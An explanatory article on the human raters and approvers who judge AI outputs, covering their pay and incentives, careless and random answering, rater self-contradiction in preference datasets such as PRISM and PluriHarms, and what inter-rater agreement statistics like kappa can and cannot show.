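# Human raters and approvers of AI outputs who have no stake in the result

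## Who rates and approves AI outputs, and what does it mean to have no stake?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns by predicting the next word across a vast body of text. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it helpful, since plenty of fluent text is wrong or beside the point. Nobody has written down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to judge the outputs. A *rater* (many papers prefer "annotator" or "labeller") scores, compares or labels an AI system's outputs. An *approver* must consent before an output or action takes effect.

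### The jobs

Paid contractors do most of the rating behind the best-known models. Typically a contractor reads a prompt and two responses, then marks which response is better and by how much. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows several versions of the rating form, including a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie, which forces a choice. For training, developers commonly reduce the answer to a *preference label*, which records only which response was better.

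The workforce is large. The journalist Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review. The following week, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that, according to an internal document, some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

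Other raters are users whom nobody has hired to rate. Visitors to Arena, a public leaderboard, see answers from two models side by side and vote for one or call a tie. Many chat applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI has at times shown ChatGPT users two replies and asked which they prefer. Lambert once got two replies so close in content that any single choice between them would be mostly noise.

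Approvers are closer to the consequences than raters are. A programmer clicks "allow" before a coding agent runs a command, and an editor signs off an article that a model drafted. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer on Google projects at the consulting firm Accenture, explains that writers in her role have to fix every error an AI tool makes before the text reaches the client. Her account appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity.

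### From a label to a trained model

Developers usually train a chatbot on preference labels in two steps. They first train a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses to prompts, adjusting it until the responses that raters preferred tend to score higher. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted share of people who prefer response 1 depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%, and if response 1 scores about 2.2 higher, it is 90%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs.

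Developers now mix human labels with labels that other AI systems generate, in proportions that Lambert describes as unknown for the latest models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the published documentation of six model families from five companies and found that it mostly describes the format of the rating task well, but gives few details on how the companies select and train human raters.

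### Three kinds of stake

A *stake* is something a person gains or loses depending on whether their judgement is right. It can be part of the outcome itself, as for a programmer who may lose a week's files by approving a bad command. It can be pay or continued employment, as for a rater who loses work after failing a quality check. It can also be reputation, as for a lawyer who signs a brief that an AI drafted.

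A contractor can easily lack the first of these. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows Katya, a laid-off content marketer who took work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Nobody told her what the project was meant to achieve or whose AI it was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". Even a contractor who knows the client won't see what effect a given label had, because developers pool labels from all raters. The employer can't see it either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it nearly impossible to judge a single rater by the finished model's performance, which rules out the obvious fix of paying raters according to how the model turns out.

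The same contractor may depend heavily on the pay. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* profiles four freelance journalists who took such work. One of them, Bisma Farooq in India, earned more by completing more tasks and kept going for a time to pay bills. Katya signed up while short of money for rent. The first project stopped two days after Katya joined, and managers cancelled it a few days later. When the next offer came, on a Sunday evening with 45 minutes' notice, Katya accepted and worked until unable to stay awake.

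Advertised pay for AI training work is higher than the pay workers report. On December 5, 2026, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gave $400 as the going advertised rate for attorneys. The 160 people who answered AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey reported a median of $15 an hour. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) found that generalist raters on Google's AI products started at $16, while "super raters", mostly holders of advanced degrees, started at $20 or more. These figures can all be true, because an advertised rate covers only the hours when there is work, and 66% of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, mostly without pay. The survey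 also probably over-represents people with a grievance, since it went out through social media and worker networks after a pilot among union members.

Pay gives raters a stake in the judgement only if somebody checks it, because a flat fee per label is the same for a right answer and a wrong one. Contractors often describe a stake in speed instead. Of the survey's respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker at the vendor Telus said raters might have five minutes to decide whether a three-hour video broke the rules, and a rater who took ten minutes was paid for five. On some projects at another vendor, Outlier, a task expired if it ran past its limit, and the worker was paid nothing for it. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely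 clear. The journalist Josh Dzieza, in a passage that Longreads excerpts, calls those standards a "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics" on each platform.

Raters also have little reputation at stake. Their names aren't attached to their labels, and one contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that non-disclosure agreements keep the details of the work off a résumé, so even years of good rating are hard to show to the next employer. Errors do affect Kirk's team at Accenture. When a client finds one, the writers have to search the version history to prove that the tool introduced it, and Kirk estimates that answering such complaints takes up a quarter of their day. Arena voters have neither pay nor a reputation to protect. They may care about the question, but they can already see both answers when they vote, and the vote changes only the ranking.

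Some raters have a stake in the AI doing badly, since 36% of the survey's respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Raters with no stake may still care about the work, so the lack of a stake does not settle how they behave. Katya liked the work, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity's interviewees often took pride in theirs.

### Five causes of a bad label

A pair of responses in Lambert's book shows how many different things can go wrong when a rater chooses between two outputs. The prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. Poem A opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule throughout. Poem B opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it at the first word. A buyer of preference data would expect the label "A", but the five raters described next choose B.

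| Cause | What the rater does | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low effort | Clicks B without reading either poem | A reason to read |
| Lack of skill | Reads both, but thinks the rule asks for a g somewhere in each sentence, and so sees no fault in B | Training, clearer instructions |
| No opinion | Has to say which poem is more moving, has no view, and picks B because the form has no tie | A "tie" or "don't know" button |
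| Honest disagreement | Sees the broken rule and still finds B the better reply, because it reads more like a poem | Nothing: the label is accurate |
| Deliberate wrong answer | Sees that A is better and picks B to spoil the data | Finding and removing the rater |

The dataset holds the same entry in all five cases. The remedies have almost nothing in common, though, and a developer who mistakes one cause for another will waste money or do damage. A bonus for care does nothing for a rater who has misunderstood the rule. Dismissing everyone who disagrees with the majority throws out honest minority taste along with the guessers. (Lambert considers the rule-breaking poem the weaker one as verse, too. Not every reader will.)

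Employers cause some of the raters' lack of skill. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 46% of respondents said they were given tasks without adequate training at least several times a week. The study also reports that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised material they could not judge and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

Cox spoke to a contractor who admits to sabotaging ratings. This person, who has trained models for several companies, will either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worst output on purpose, and doubts that it matters much when hundreds of others are rating as well. One anonymous account doesn't show how common this is, but the contractor is right about the effect of one person. In a large enough pool, a single rater's labels, good or bad, hardly change the model.

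### The commitment rate

To reason about carelessness in numbers, Liu and colleagues reduce it to one quantity, the *commitment rate*, written η (the Greek letter eta). For each item, a rater with commitment rate η judges with care with probability η. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. If p is the share of careful people who would prefer response A, then the chance that this rater's label says "A" is

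ηp + (1 − η)/2, which is the same as ½ + η(p − ½).

If 90% of careful people prefer response A in a pair, a rater with η = 0.6 chooses A with probability (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74. The probability would be 0.90 at η = 1, and at η = 0 it is 0.50 for any pair of responses.

The second form of the expression shows that a rate of 74% for A could come from careless raters judging a clear case, or from perfectly careful raters judging a case on which 26% of people sincerely prefer B. We cannot tell which from the labels on that pair. When opinion splits evenly (p = ½), η drops out, and the label is equally likely to be A or B however hard the rater tries.

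The model accounts for two of the five goldfish raters. The one who does not read is modeled as a coin flip, and the one who honestly disagrees is part of p. A careful rater with no opinion looks the same as a coin flip. A rater who misreads the instructions counts as careful in the model but draws from the wrong p, and a saboteur does worse than chance, which no value of η between 0 and 1 can produce. Liu and colleagues also simplify by holding η constant across items, though a real rater probably skims long responses and reads short ones. η is still useful as a measure of random answering, and Liu and colleagues base both their monitoring methods and their payment contracts on it.

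### Why an indifferent rater cuts effort

Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels, and do not assume bad intentions. They add that if raters are not monitored, human nature will lead them to give random answers to save effort. A small calculation shows how strong this incentive is and how much monitoring is needed to counter it.

Suppose a label pays $0.50 and takes 120 seconds to do carefully or 10 seconds to do at random. A rater would earn $15 an hour by labeling carefully, also the median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, and $180 an hour by labeling at random.

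Suppose the employer checks 2% of labels and dismisses a rater at the first failure. A rater who labels by coin flip fails half the checks, so each label carries a 1% chance of dismissal. That rater lasts 100 labels on average and earns $50 in about 17 minutes, while careful work would earn about $4 in the same time. Dismissal therefore deters guessing only if it costs the rater more than about $46 in future earnings.

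The threshold is also $46 for a rater who guesses only occasionally. Each guess saves 110 seconds, worth 46 cents at the careful rate, and carries a 1% risk of dismissal; 46 cents divided by 1% is $46. A rater who guesses on one item in five (η = 0.8) lasts 500 labels instead of 100 and makes the same gain more slowly.

Checking 4% of labels instead of 2% halves the threshold to $23, while errors in the checking raise it. If careful labels also fail one check in ten, perhaps because the checker has different taste, care reduces the risk but no longer removes it, and the threshold rises to about $57. Real platforms may be much worse. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and one Outlier contractor was suspended for three months without pay and came to believe that an automated flag was the only cause. A rater who expects to lose the account at random has less reason to protect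 it by reading carefully.

Whether $46 is a lot depends on the job. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, worth about $435. For someone with a steady position and no other work to turn to, losing even one week's pay would be more than nine times that $46, so a 2% check is more than enough to outweigh the gain from guessing. But more than half of the respondents had at least one other job, and for them the loss is smaller. A contractor on a project like Katya's first one, which might end within the week, may have almost no future earnings to lose.

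## How often do raters answer at random or without an opinion?

The contractor who told Cox about choosing outputs at random, or picking the worst one on purpose, also admitted to feeling guilty about the work at first. More accounts like this wouldn't show how common such raters are, because the people who come forward are self-selected. Cox's article asks people who review prompts for AI companies to get in touch, and a contractor who reads every response and picks the better one has little reason to do so.

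Developers publish little about how their raters behave, so most of the numbers come from online surveys. People who fill in surveys for a small fee have about as little at stake in their answers as raters do, and researchers often recruit both from the same websites.

### Careless answers in online surveys

Psychologists call it *careless responding* when someone answers without properly reading or considering the question. *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 96 studies from a ten-year period that had recruited paid participants online. Of these, 51 had checked for careless responding, and 48 of those reported how many careless participants they found. The pooled rate was 11.7% (95% confidence interval 7.6% to 16.5%).

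Individual studies found very different rates. In one study on the recruitment site Prolific, 4 of 812 people (0.5%) failed a single check question (when did you last fly to Mars?). Another study, on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, Mechanical Turk (MTurk), used four attention checks and four tests of whether a person's answers made sense together, and flagged 446 of 1,010 people (44%).

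Jones and colleagues found higher rates of careless responding on MTurk and in studies with more checks. Extra checks raise the measured rate because they catch more careless people and wrongly flag more careful ones. If one failure is enough for exclusion and a careless person has an even chance of passing each check, one check catches half of the careless people and three catch 88%. If careful people fail 2% of checks, eight checks wrongly flag 15% of them.

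Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, paid participants on MTurk, Connect and Prolific $1.15 each to take the same survey, which contained 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who reads the statements should tend to agree with one of each pair and disagree with the other, so their answers should correlate negatively across the pairs. The correlation was positive for 48% of participants on MTurk, 1% on Connect, and none on Prolific. Restricting the MTurk sample to people with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% lowered its figure only to 43%.

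Kay's MTurk figures probably understate carelessness. A person who clicks at random will show a positive correlation only about half the time, so a sample in which 48% show one could consist almost entirely of random clickers.

However, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compared five sources of participants and found that almost everyone on MTurk passed at least two of three attention checks. The two results can both be true, because an instruction such as "select strongly agree" is easier to spot than a contradiction between two distant items, particularly for someone who has seen hundreds of such instructions. Kay also removed the people who failed common checks, and the problem remained.

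Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, also found better data quality on Prolific than on MTurk. Besides attention, they tested whether participants remembered earlier information and had a unique internet address. Kay quotes their estimate that 73.6% of MTurk participants were careless. But someone who read every word could still fail some of their tests because of a poor memory or because a flatmate took the same survey from the same internet address.

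None of these percentages converts directly into the commitment rate η, the share of items a rater judges with care. The average η is 0.9 both in a pool where 10% of people guess on every item and in one where everyone guesses on 10% of items, and a single check would flag about the same share of people in each. Removing those people would eliminate the guessing in the first pool, but the raters left in the second would still guess on 10% of items.

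AI contractors may also behave differently from the people in either survey. Their jobs can last for months, some employers have staff who review the labels, and companies dismiss people for using AI to do the work, among other things. I expect this makes them more careful than anonymous survey-takers, but I can't confirm this from the survey figures.

### Satisficing and non-attitudes

To answer a question properly, a person has to understand it, search memory, form a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the options on the form. The political psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that people often cut this process short once they have an acceptable answer. He called this *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on a good-enough option. In the mild form, people go through every step less thoroughly, while in the severe form they skip memory and judgement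 and pick whatever looks acceptable. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common with hard questions and among people with little ability or motivation.

Raters can satisfice without answering at random. For example, a rater might compare two long answers about tax law by always picking the one with tidier headings, which saves effort but produces the same label every time.

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after comparing the same Americans' answers to political questions repeated over several interviews. On several issues, a person's earlier answer barely predicted the later one. Gradual changes of mind could explain some of this, but they should make answers four years apart match less well than answers two years apart. On one question, about leaving electric power and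 housing to private business, answers matched about equally well over both intervals. Converse concluded that a minority had a fixed view and the rest answered more or less at random. They may have answered only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Collecting two preference labels from each rater isn't enough to distinguish random answers from weak preferences. If 40% of raters have a fixed preference between two responses and the other 60% have none and flip a coin, 70% will give the same label both times. That sounds fairly reliable, even though most of the raters have no opinion. The same 70% would also arise if every rater had a weak preference and chose the favoured response 82% of the time.

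### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, apply this research to AI ratings. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes each rater has a preference to report, and that researchers should check this assumption before debating how to combine the labels. To do so, they look for people who gave different scores to the same or nearly the same thing.

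Few preference datasets allow that, because developers seldom ask one person about the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that did. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and score the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people score 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Both teams recruited through Prolific, the platform that did well in Kay's test.

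Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to two similar items, and counted the pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

They then looked closely at 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, and sorted them into four kinds.

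| Kind | What the rater is doing | Example and scores | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | Scoring something on which they have no preference | An ordinary friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | Making up a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
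| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task or the text | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but unsettled | Caring about the issue without having made up their mind | A reply agreeing with a user's condemnation of people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

The 57% is 25 of the 44 contradictions, not a share of all ratings or raters. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 cases because the scores clashed, and they acknowledge that this rules out any estimate of how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The 25 cases are under 4% of the 683 candidate pairs, but that isn't a good estimate either, because people without an opinion will sometimes give the same score twice.

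They also sorted the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They classed all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and they take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. I don't think it is much evidence, because their profile of a non-attitude included content that nobody could care about, and small talk was nearly bound to fit it.

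### Were the PRISM ratings really repeated?

Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies. In the other 71, the rater scored different replies to the same or a very similar prompt, and a careful rater may well give different replies different scores.

The design of PRISM suggests that participants scored the identical replies together, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as rated on different occasions, like Converse's interviews. After the opening message, each participant continued with one model, which gave two replies at every turn for the participant to score. A model can easily produce the same reply twice. In one of the 44 cases, a participant sent a thank-you message and gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies that mention tips on investing money. The two copies were almost certainly side by side on the screen, since it is very unlikely that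 one person sent the same thanks in two conversations and got the same sentence about investments both times.

Kirk and colleagues found spikes in the scores at 1, 50 and 100, and attribute the one at 50 to people not moving the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a 50. Someone who sees the same text twice, scores one copy and ignores the other is sensibly saving effort and has not changed their mind. The resulting label can't mislead a reward model either, since the model necessarily gives identical texts the same score.

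This doesn't explain everything. The rater scored the reply to "Hello" three times, and a model gave at most two replies per turn, so the rater must have seen the reply on at least two turns. A swing from 10 to 100 is also too large to explain by an untouched slider.

Ghafouri and colleagues' report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs also needs caution. That figure is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. It fits much better with a larger pool of 43,933 pairs in one of their appendices, of which 55% were inconsistent. PRISM participants scored up to four models' replies to each opening message, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt, which raters should ideally score differently.

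### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. For four of these pairs, which supply 392 of the observations, Ghafouri and colleagues expected a careful rater to give the two prompts different scores. In one pair, for example, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils.

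The breakdown in their appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored one prompt more than 15 points above the other in the direction they predicted. Those raters noticed a real difference. Excluding their cases reduces the count to 134, or 20% of the observations.

The three remaining pairs are better evidence, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. For these pairs, 29% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 15 points apart, and 17% gave scores more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls "ignoring alarms" and 0 to a request to raise the reactor's output while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

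How bad this is depends on whether the prompts really are equivalent. Raters as a group scored the first reactor prompt at 80 and the second at 65, so evidently many of them found the second less alarming. In another supposedly equivalent pair, both prompts are about finding the weaknesses in an app, but only one includes the words "without exploiting them". Elsewhere in the same analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a statement of safe intent as a good reason for a lower harm score.

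### What happens when the inconsistent raters go

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points, because inconsistent raters are more permissive.

Both numbers look too large. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping either group would move the overall average by only half that, about 6.6 points.

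To count the flips, they repeatedly drew five raters at random and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts, which would be 11% of the dataset's 150. It changed on another 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together, the two counts are 18.7% of the dataset, which may be where the published figure came from. Borderline prompts also flip easily, and Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with them.

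I'm more worried about the measure of inconsistency. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance in random batches of that person's scores. They did not compare scores on pairs of similar prompts. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme doesn't help predict the person's scores. Most raters had ratios below 1, which is some evidence against widespread random answering.

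But a theme in PluriHarms can contain both mild and severe prompts, because Li and colleagues wrote them to span the whole range. Someone who gives 95 to everything that mentions self-harm will have a low ratio and count as consistent and strict. Someone who separates a worried parent's question from a request for instructions will have a higher ratio and a lower average score, and so count as inconsistent and permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues found this link between consistency and strictness, but it could arise even if no rater was careless or lacked an opinion.

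They also do not show that filtering produces a better model, and they call this an open empirical question. Without an independent standard for which prompts are harmful, a changed verdict could be a correction or a new mistake.

### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that careless reading explains all these contradictions. The contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and score the unambiguous items sensibly. They also vary with wording and content, which suggests that random error is not the only cause. If careless reading were the full explanation, better supervision would solve the problem, and there would be no need to ask whether raters have preferences at all.

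Li and colleagues used three attention checks and removed the 8 of 108 people who failed any of them. Passing all three is weak evidence that a rater read every item, because someone who reads only 80% of items and guesses on the rest would still pass about 60% of the time, counting lucky guesses.

The unambiguous prompts are more informative. Li and colleagues included three plainly harmless prompts, which had an average rating of 7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and three plainly harmful ones, which averaged 92. Random ratings would average about 50. So even if every careful rater gave the harmless prompts a 0, random ratings could make up no more than about 13% of the ratings on them.

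The better reply is that the gaps between raters' scores for equivalent prompts vary with content, which guessing at the same rate throughout can't explain. For one equivalent pair, about where Goldman Sachs executives went to university or what they studied, only 5% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart. If guessing caused all of those gaps, it would have affected roughly 8% of the pairs of scores. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters had a gap that large.

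A hurried rater doesn't guess equally often on every question, though. A question about a banker's degree is harmless at a glance, but the reactor prompts take some reading. A rater who skims will catch "ignoring alarms" in one reactor prompt and "maximize reactor power output" in the other, and give them very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues would classify this as a constructed preference, and it is also what Krosnick meant by satisficing. I think Ghafouri and colleagues' reply rules out raters who click blindly, but not those who skim.

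An experiment could test whether raters contradict themselves because they skim or because they have no opinion, and it would do so better than reanalyzing old data. Researchers could show the same people the same items some weeks apart, offer half of them an "unsure" button, and separately vary whether they earn a bonus for careful work. If the contradictions come from skimming, the bonus should reduce them. If people have no opinion, the bonus should have little effect, and many of the contradictory answers should change to "unsure" when the button is available. The button alone would not be enough to distinguish the two, because raters who skim might also press it to finish quickly.

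## What does agreement between raters show?

Developers often have several people rate the same output and report how much they agree. High agreement is some evidence that the labels are good. It is weaker evidence that the raters tried, because careful raters disagree about close calls, and careless ones can agree by luck or by taking the same shortcut.

### Measures of agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items that two raters label the same way. With three or more raters, researchers usually average over all the pairs. Raw agreement includes matches that happen by chance, so two people who each flip a coin to choose between two responses will agree about half the time.

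*Cohen's kappa* removes the part that luck would produce. The formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept their overall mix of labels but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level that luck would give, and negative for anything below that. It applies to two raters at a time. On ordered scales researchers often use a weighted version, in which "much better" against "much worse" costs more than "better" against "slightly better".

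*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters and calculates chance agreement (Pₑ) from all their labels pooled together. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three AI models classified grading criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The models agreed 80% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance, so kappa was 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43.

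*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, ordered scales and missing labels. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses it because its raters labeled different subsets of the sample.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a good agreement score. *SocialPersona* (2026), which tests personalised chatbot replies, treats an alpha below 0.67 as tentative and one above 0.80 as strong. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) describes an alpha of 0.585 as decent.

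### Two approvers and 100 outputs

Suppose two approvers review the same 100 outputs. Both approve 90, and each rejects five that the other approves, so raw agreement is 90%. But each approves 95% of the outputs, and two people who approved at that rate without reading anything would agree on (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 90.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

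This doesn't prove that they were guessing. If one checked the figures and the other checked the legal wording, all ten rejections could be correct. The lack of shared rejections means little, since two people who each rejected five outputs at random would have none in common about 77% of the time. But the kappa does show that the 90% agreement isn't evidence of checking.

If two raters approve everything, raw agreement is 100%, but kappa and alpha are undefined because their formulas divide zero by zero. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), the annotators marked every instance as not antisocial, so the study could not report alpha for that category. The annotators may well have been right, but two people who click "approve" on 100 outputs without looking produce the same record as two who carefully check 100 faultless outputs.

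Less extreme imbalances also matter. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), a study of search in engineering documents, one pair of raters agreed on 76.7% of relevance labels, with a kappa of 0.51, and another pair agreed on 77.2%, with a kappa of 0.36. The second pair's kappa was lower because more of its agreement would be expected by chance.

### Why agreement cannot reveal effort

The commitment rate η shows why chance correction doesn't solve the problem. As before, a rater picks response A with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the share of careful people who prefer A. Write *a* for η(p − ½). Two raters working independently both pick A with probability (½ + *a*)² and both pick B with probability (½ − *a*)². Adding the two gives their chance of agreeing:

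½ + 2*a*² = ½ + η²(2p − 1)²/2

Effort (η) and item clarity (2p − 1) appear only as a product, so a fall in one looks the same as a fall in the other.

| | Effort η | Careful people who prefer A, p | η × (2p − 1) | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless raters, clear items | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 65.7% |
| Careful raters, closer calls | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 65.7% |

Kappa can't distinguish these cases either. If the better response appears equally often on the left and on the right, Pₑ is 50% and kappa is 0.31 in both rows. Adding more raters of the same kind for each item doesn't help, because each new label is A with probability 0.78 in both rows.

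Agreement does set a minimum on effort, if raters who aren't trying flip coins. Since (2p − 1)² can't exceed 1, two equally careful raters who agree 65.7% of the time could have an η anywhere from 0.56 to 1, but no lower.

In published results, raters agree more when the difference between outputs is clear. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who judged which of two captions better fitted its image agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The paper attributes this partly to the choice of pairs, many of which were far apart in quality. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark in which experts compare an AI's work with a professional's, found the highest agreement for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a human's. As models improve and their responses become harder to tell apart, agreement should fall even if raters work as hard as before.

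### What recent datasets report

Early preference data offers little basis for comparison. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public datasets of 2022 have either one annotator per item or a single merged label, so outsiders can't calculate how often raters agreed. The format has also changed. OpenAI's raters in 2022 chose among several outputs at once (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*), while most later developers have trained reward models on choices between two. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2023 paper that found over 80% agreement between human judges of chatbots.

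The chipmaker NVIDIA has since published three datasets with several raters per item. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people scored single responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons and left out the tie button to discourage raters from staying neutral. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparisons with more than 6,400 raters, including specialists in science and programming. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed MultiPref, a dataset that does allow ties. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses criteria that a response either passes or fails.

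| Source | Task | Options | Tie allowed? | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Score the helpfulness of one response | 5 | No comparison | Weighted κ 0.465 at first, 0.791 after filtering |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Say which response is better, and by how much | 6, plus "neither valid" | No | Weighted κ 0.489 raw, 0.878 after filtering |
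| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Same | 6, plus "neither valid" | No | Weighted κ 0.890 after filtering |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Same | 5 | Yes | Weighted κ 0.268 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Choose the better response | 3 | Yes | 59%, weighted κ 0.40 |
| *GDPval* | Compare an AI's work with a professional's | 3 | Yes | 70.8%, with half credit for a tie against a win |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench | Say whether a medical answer meets a criterion | 2 | No | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases |
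| *MKA* | Pass or fail a response on a criterion | 2 | No | 99.8%, Fleiss' κ 0.996 |

The figures in these rows can't be used to rank the raters by diligence. The scoring rule alone can change a figure substantially. Dsouza and Kovatchev's 59% becomes 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, and under GDPval's rule, two graders who always clicked "tie" would score 100%. In HealthBench, 77% of the labels are "met", so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, and the observed 77.5% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37.

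Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded 75 skills for medical research agents, without shared reference examples to calibrate their grades beforehand, and gave the same grade to 28 of them (37.3%). In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), where experts wrote their own marking schemes for business questions, 46.7% of the pairs of scores differed by ten percentage points or less.

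The MKA figure is remarkably high by comparison. If its raters worked separately and guessed at random on any criteria they didn't judge carefully, they must have judged at least 99.8% of the criteria carefully, and the criteria must have left almost no room for opinion.

### Agreement after filtering

The researchers calculated the three NVIDIA figures near 0.8 and 0.9 after removing much of the disagreement. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they kept the three closest labels on each task, then dropped the tasks where even those three differed by more than two points. This raised the weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping the tasks with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878.

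Filtering like this can make guesswork look reliable. Suppose three raters choose at random among the six options (−3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3). Their weighted kappa is zero. In 60 of the 216 possible combinations, the three labels are within two points of each other, and the weighted kappa for those 60 is 0.83. With five random raters, every task would pass the filter, because at least three of them must favour the same response, and those three labels can't differ by more than two points.

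NVIDIA's raters clearly did better than random labeling. Only about 10% of their tasks failed the filter, whereas random labels from three raters would fail 72% of the time, and their kappa was 0.489 before any filtering. Those two figures are the evidence that the raters took care, and the kappa of 0.878 after filtering adds very little to it.

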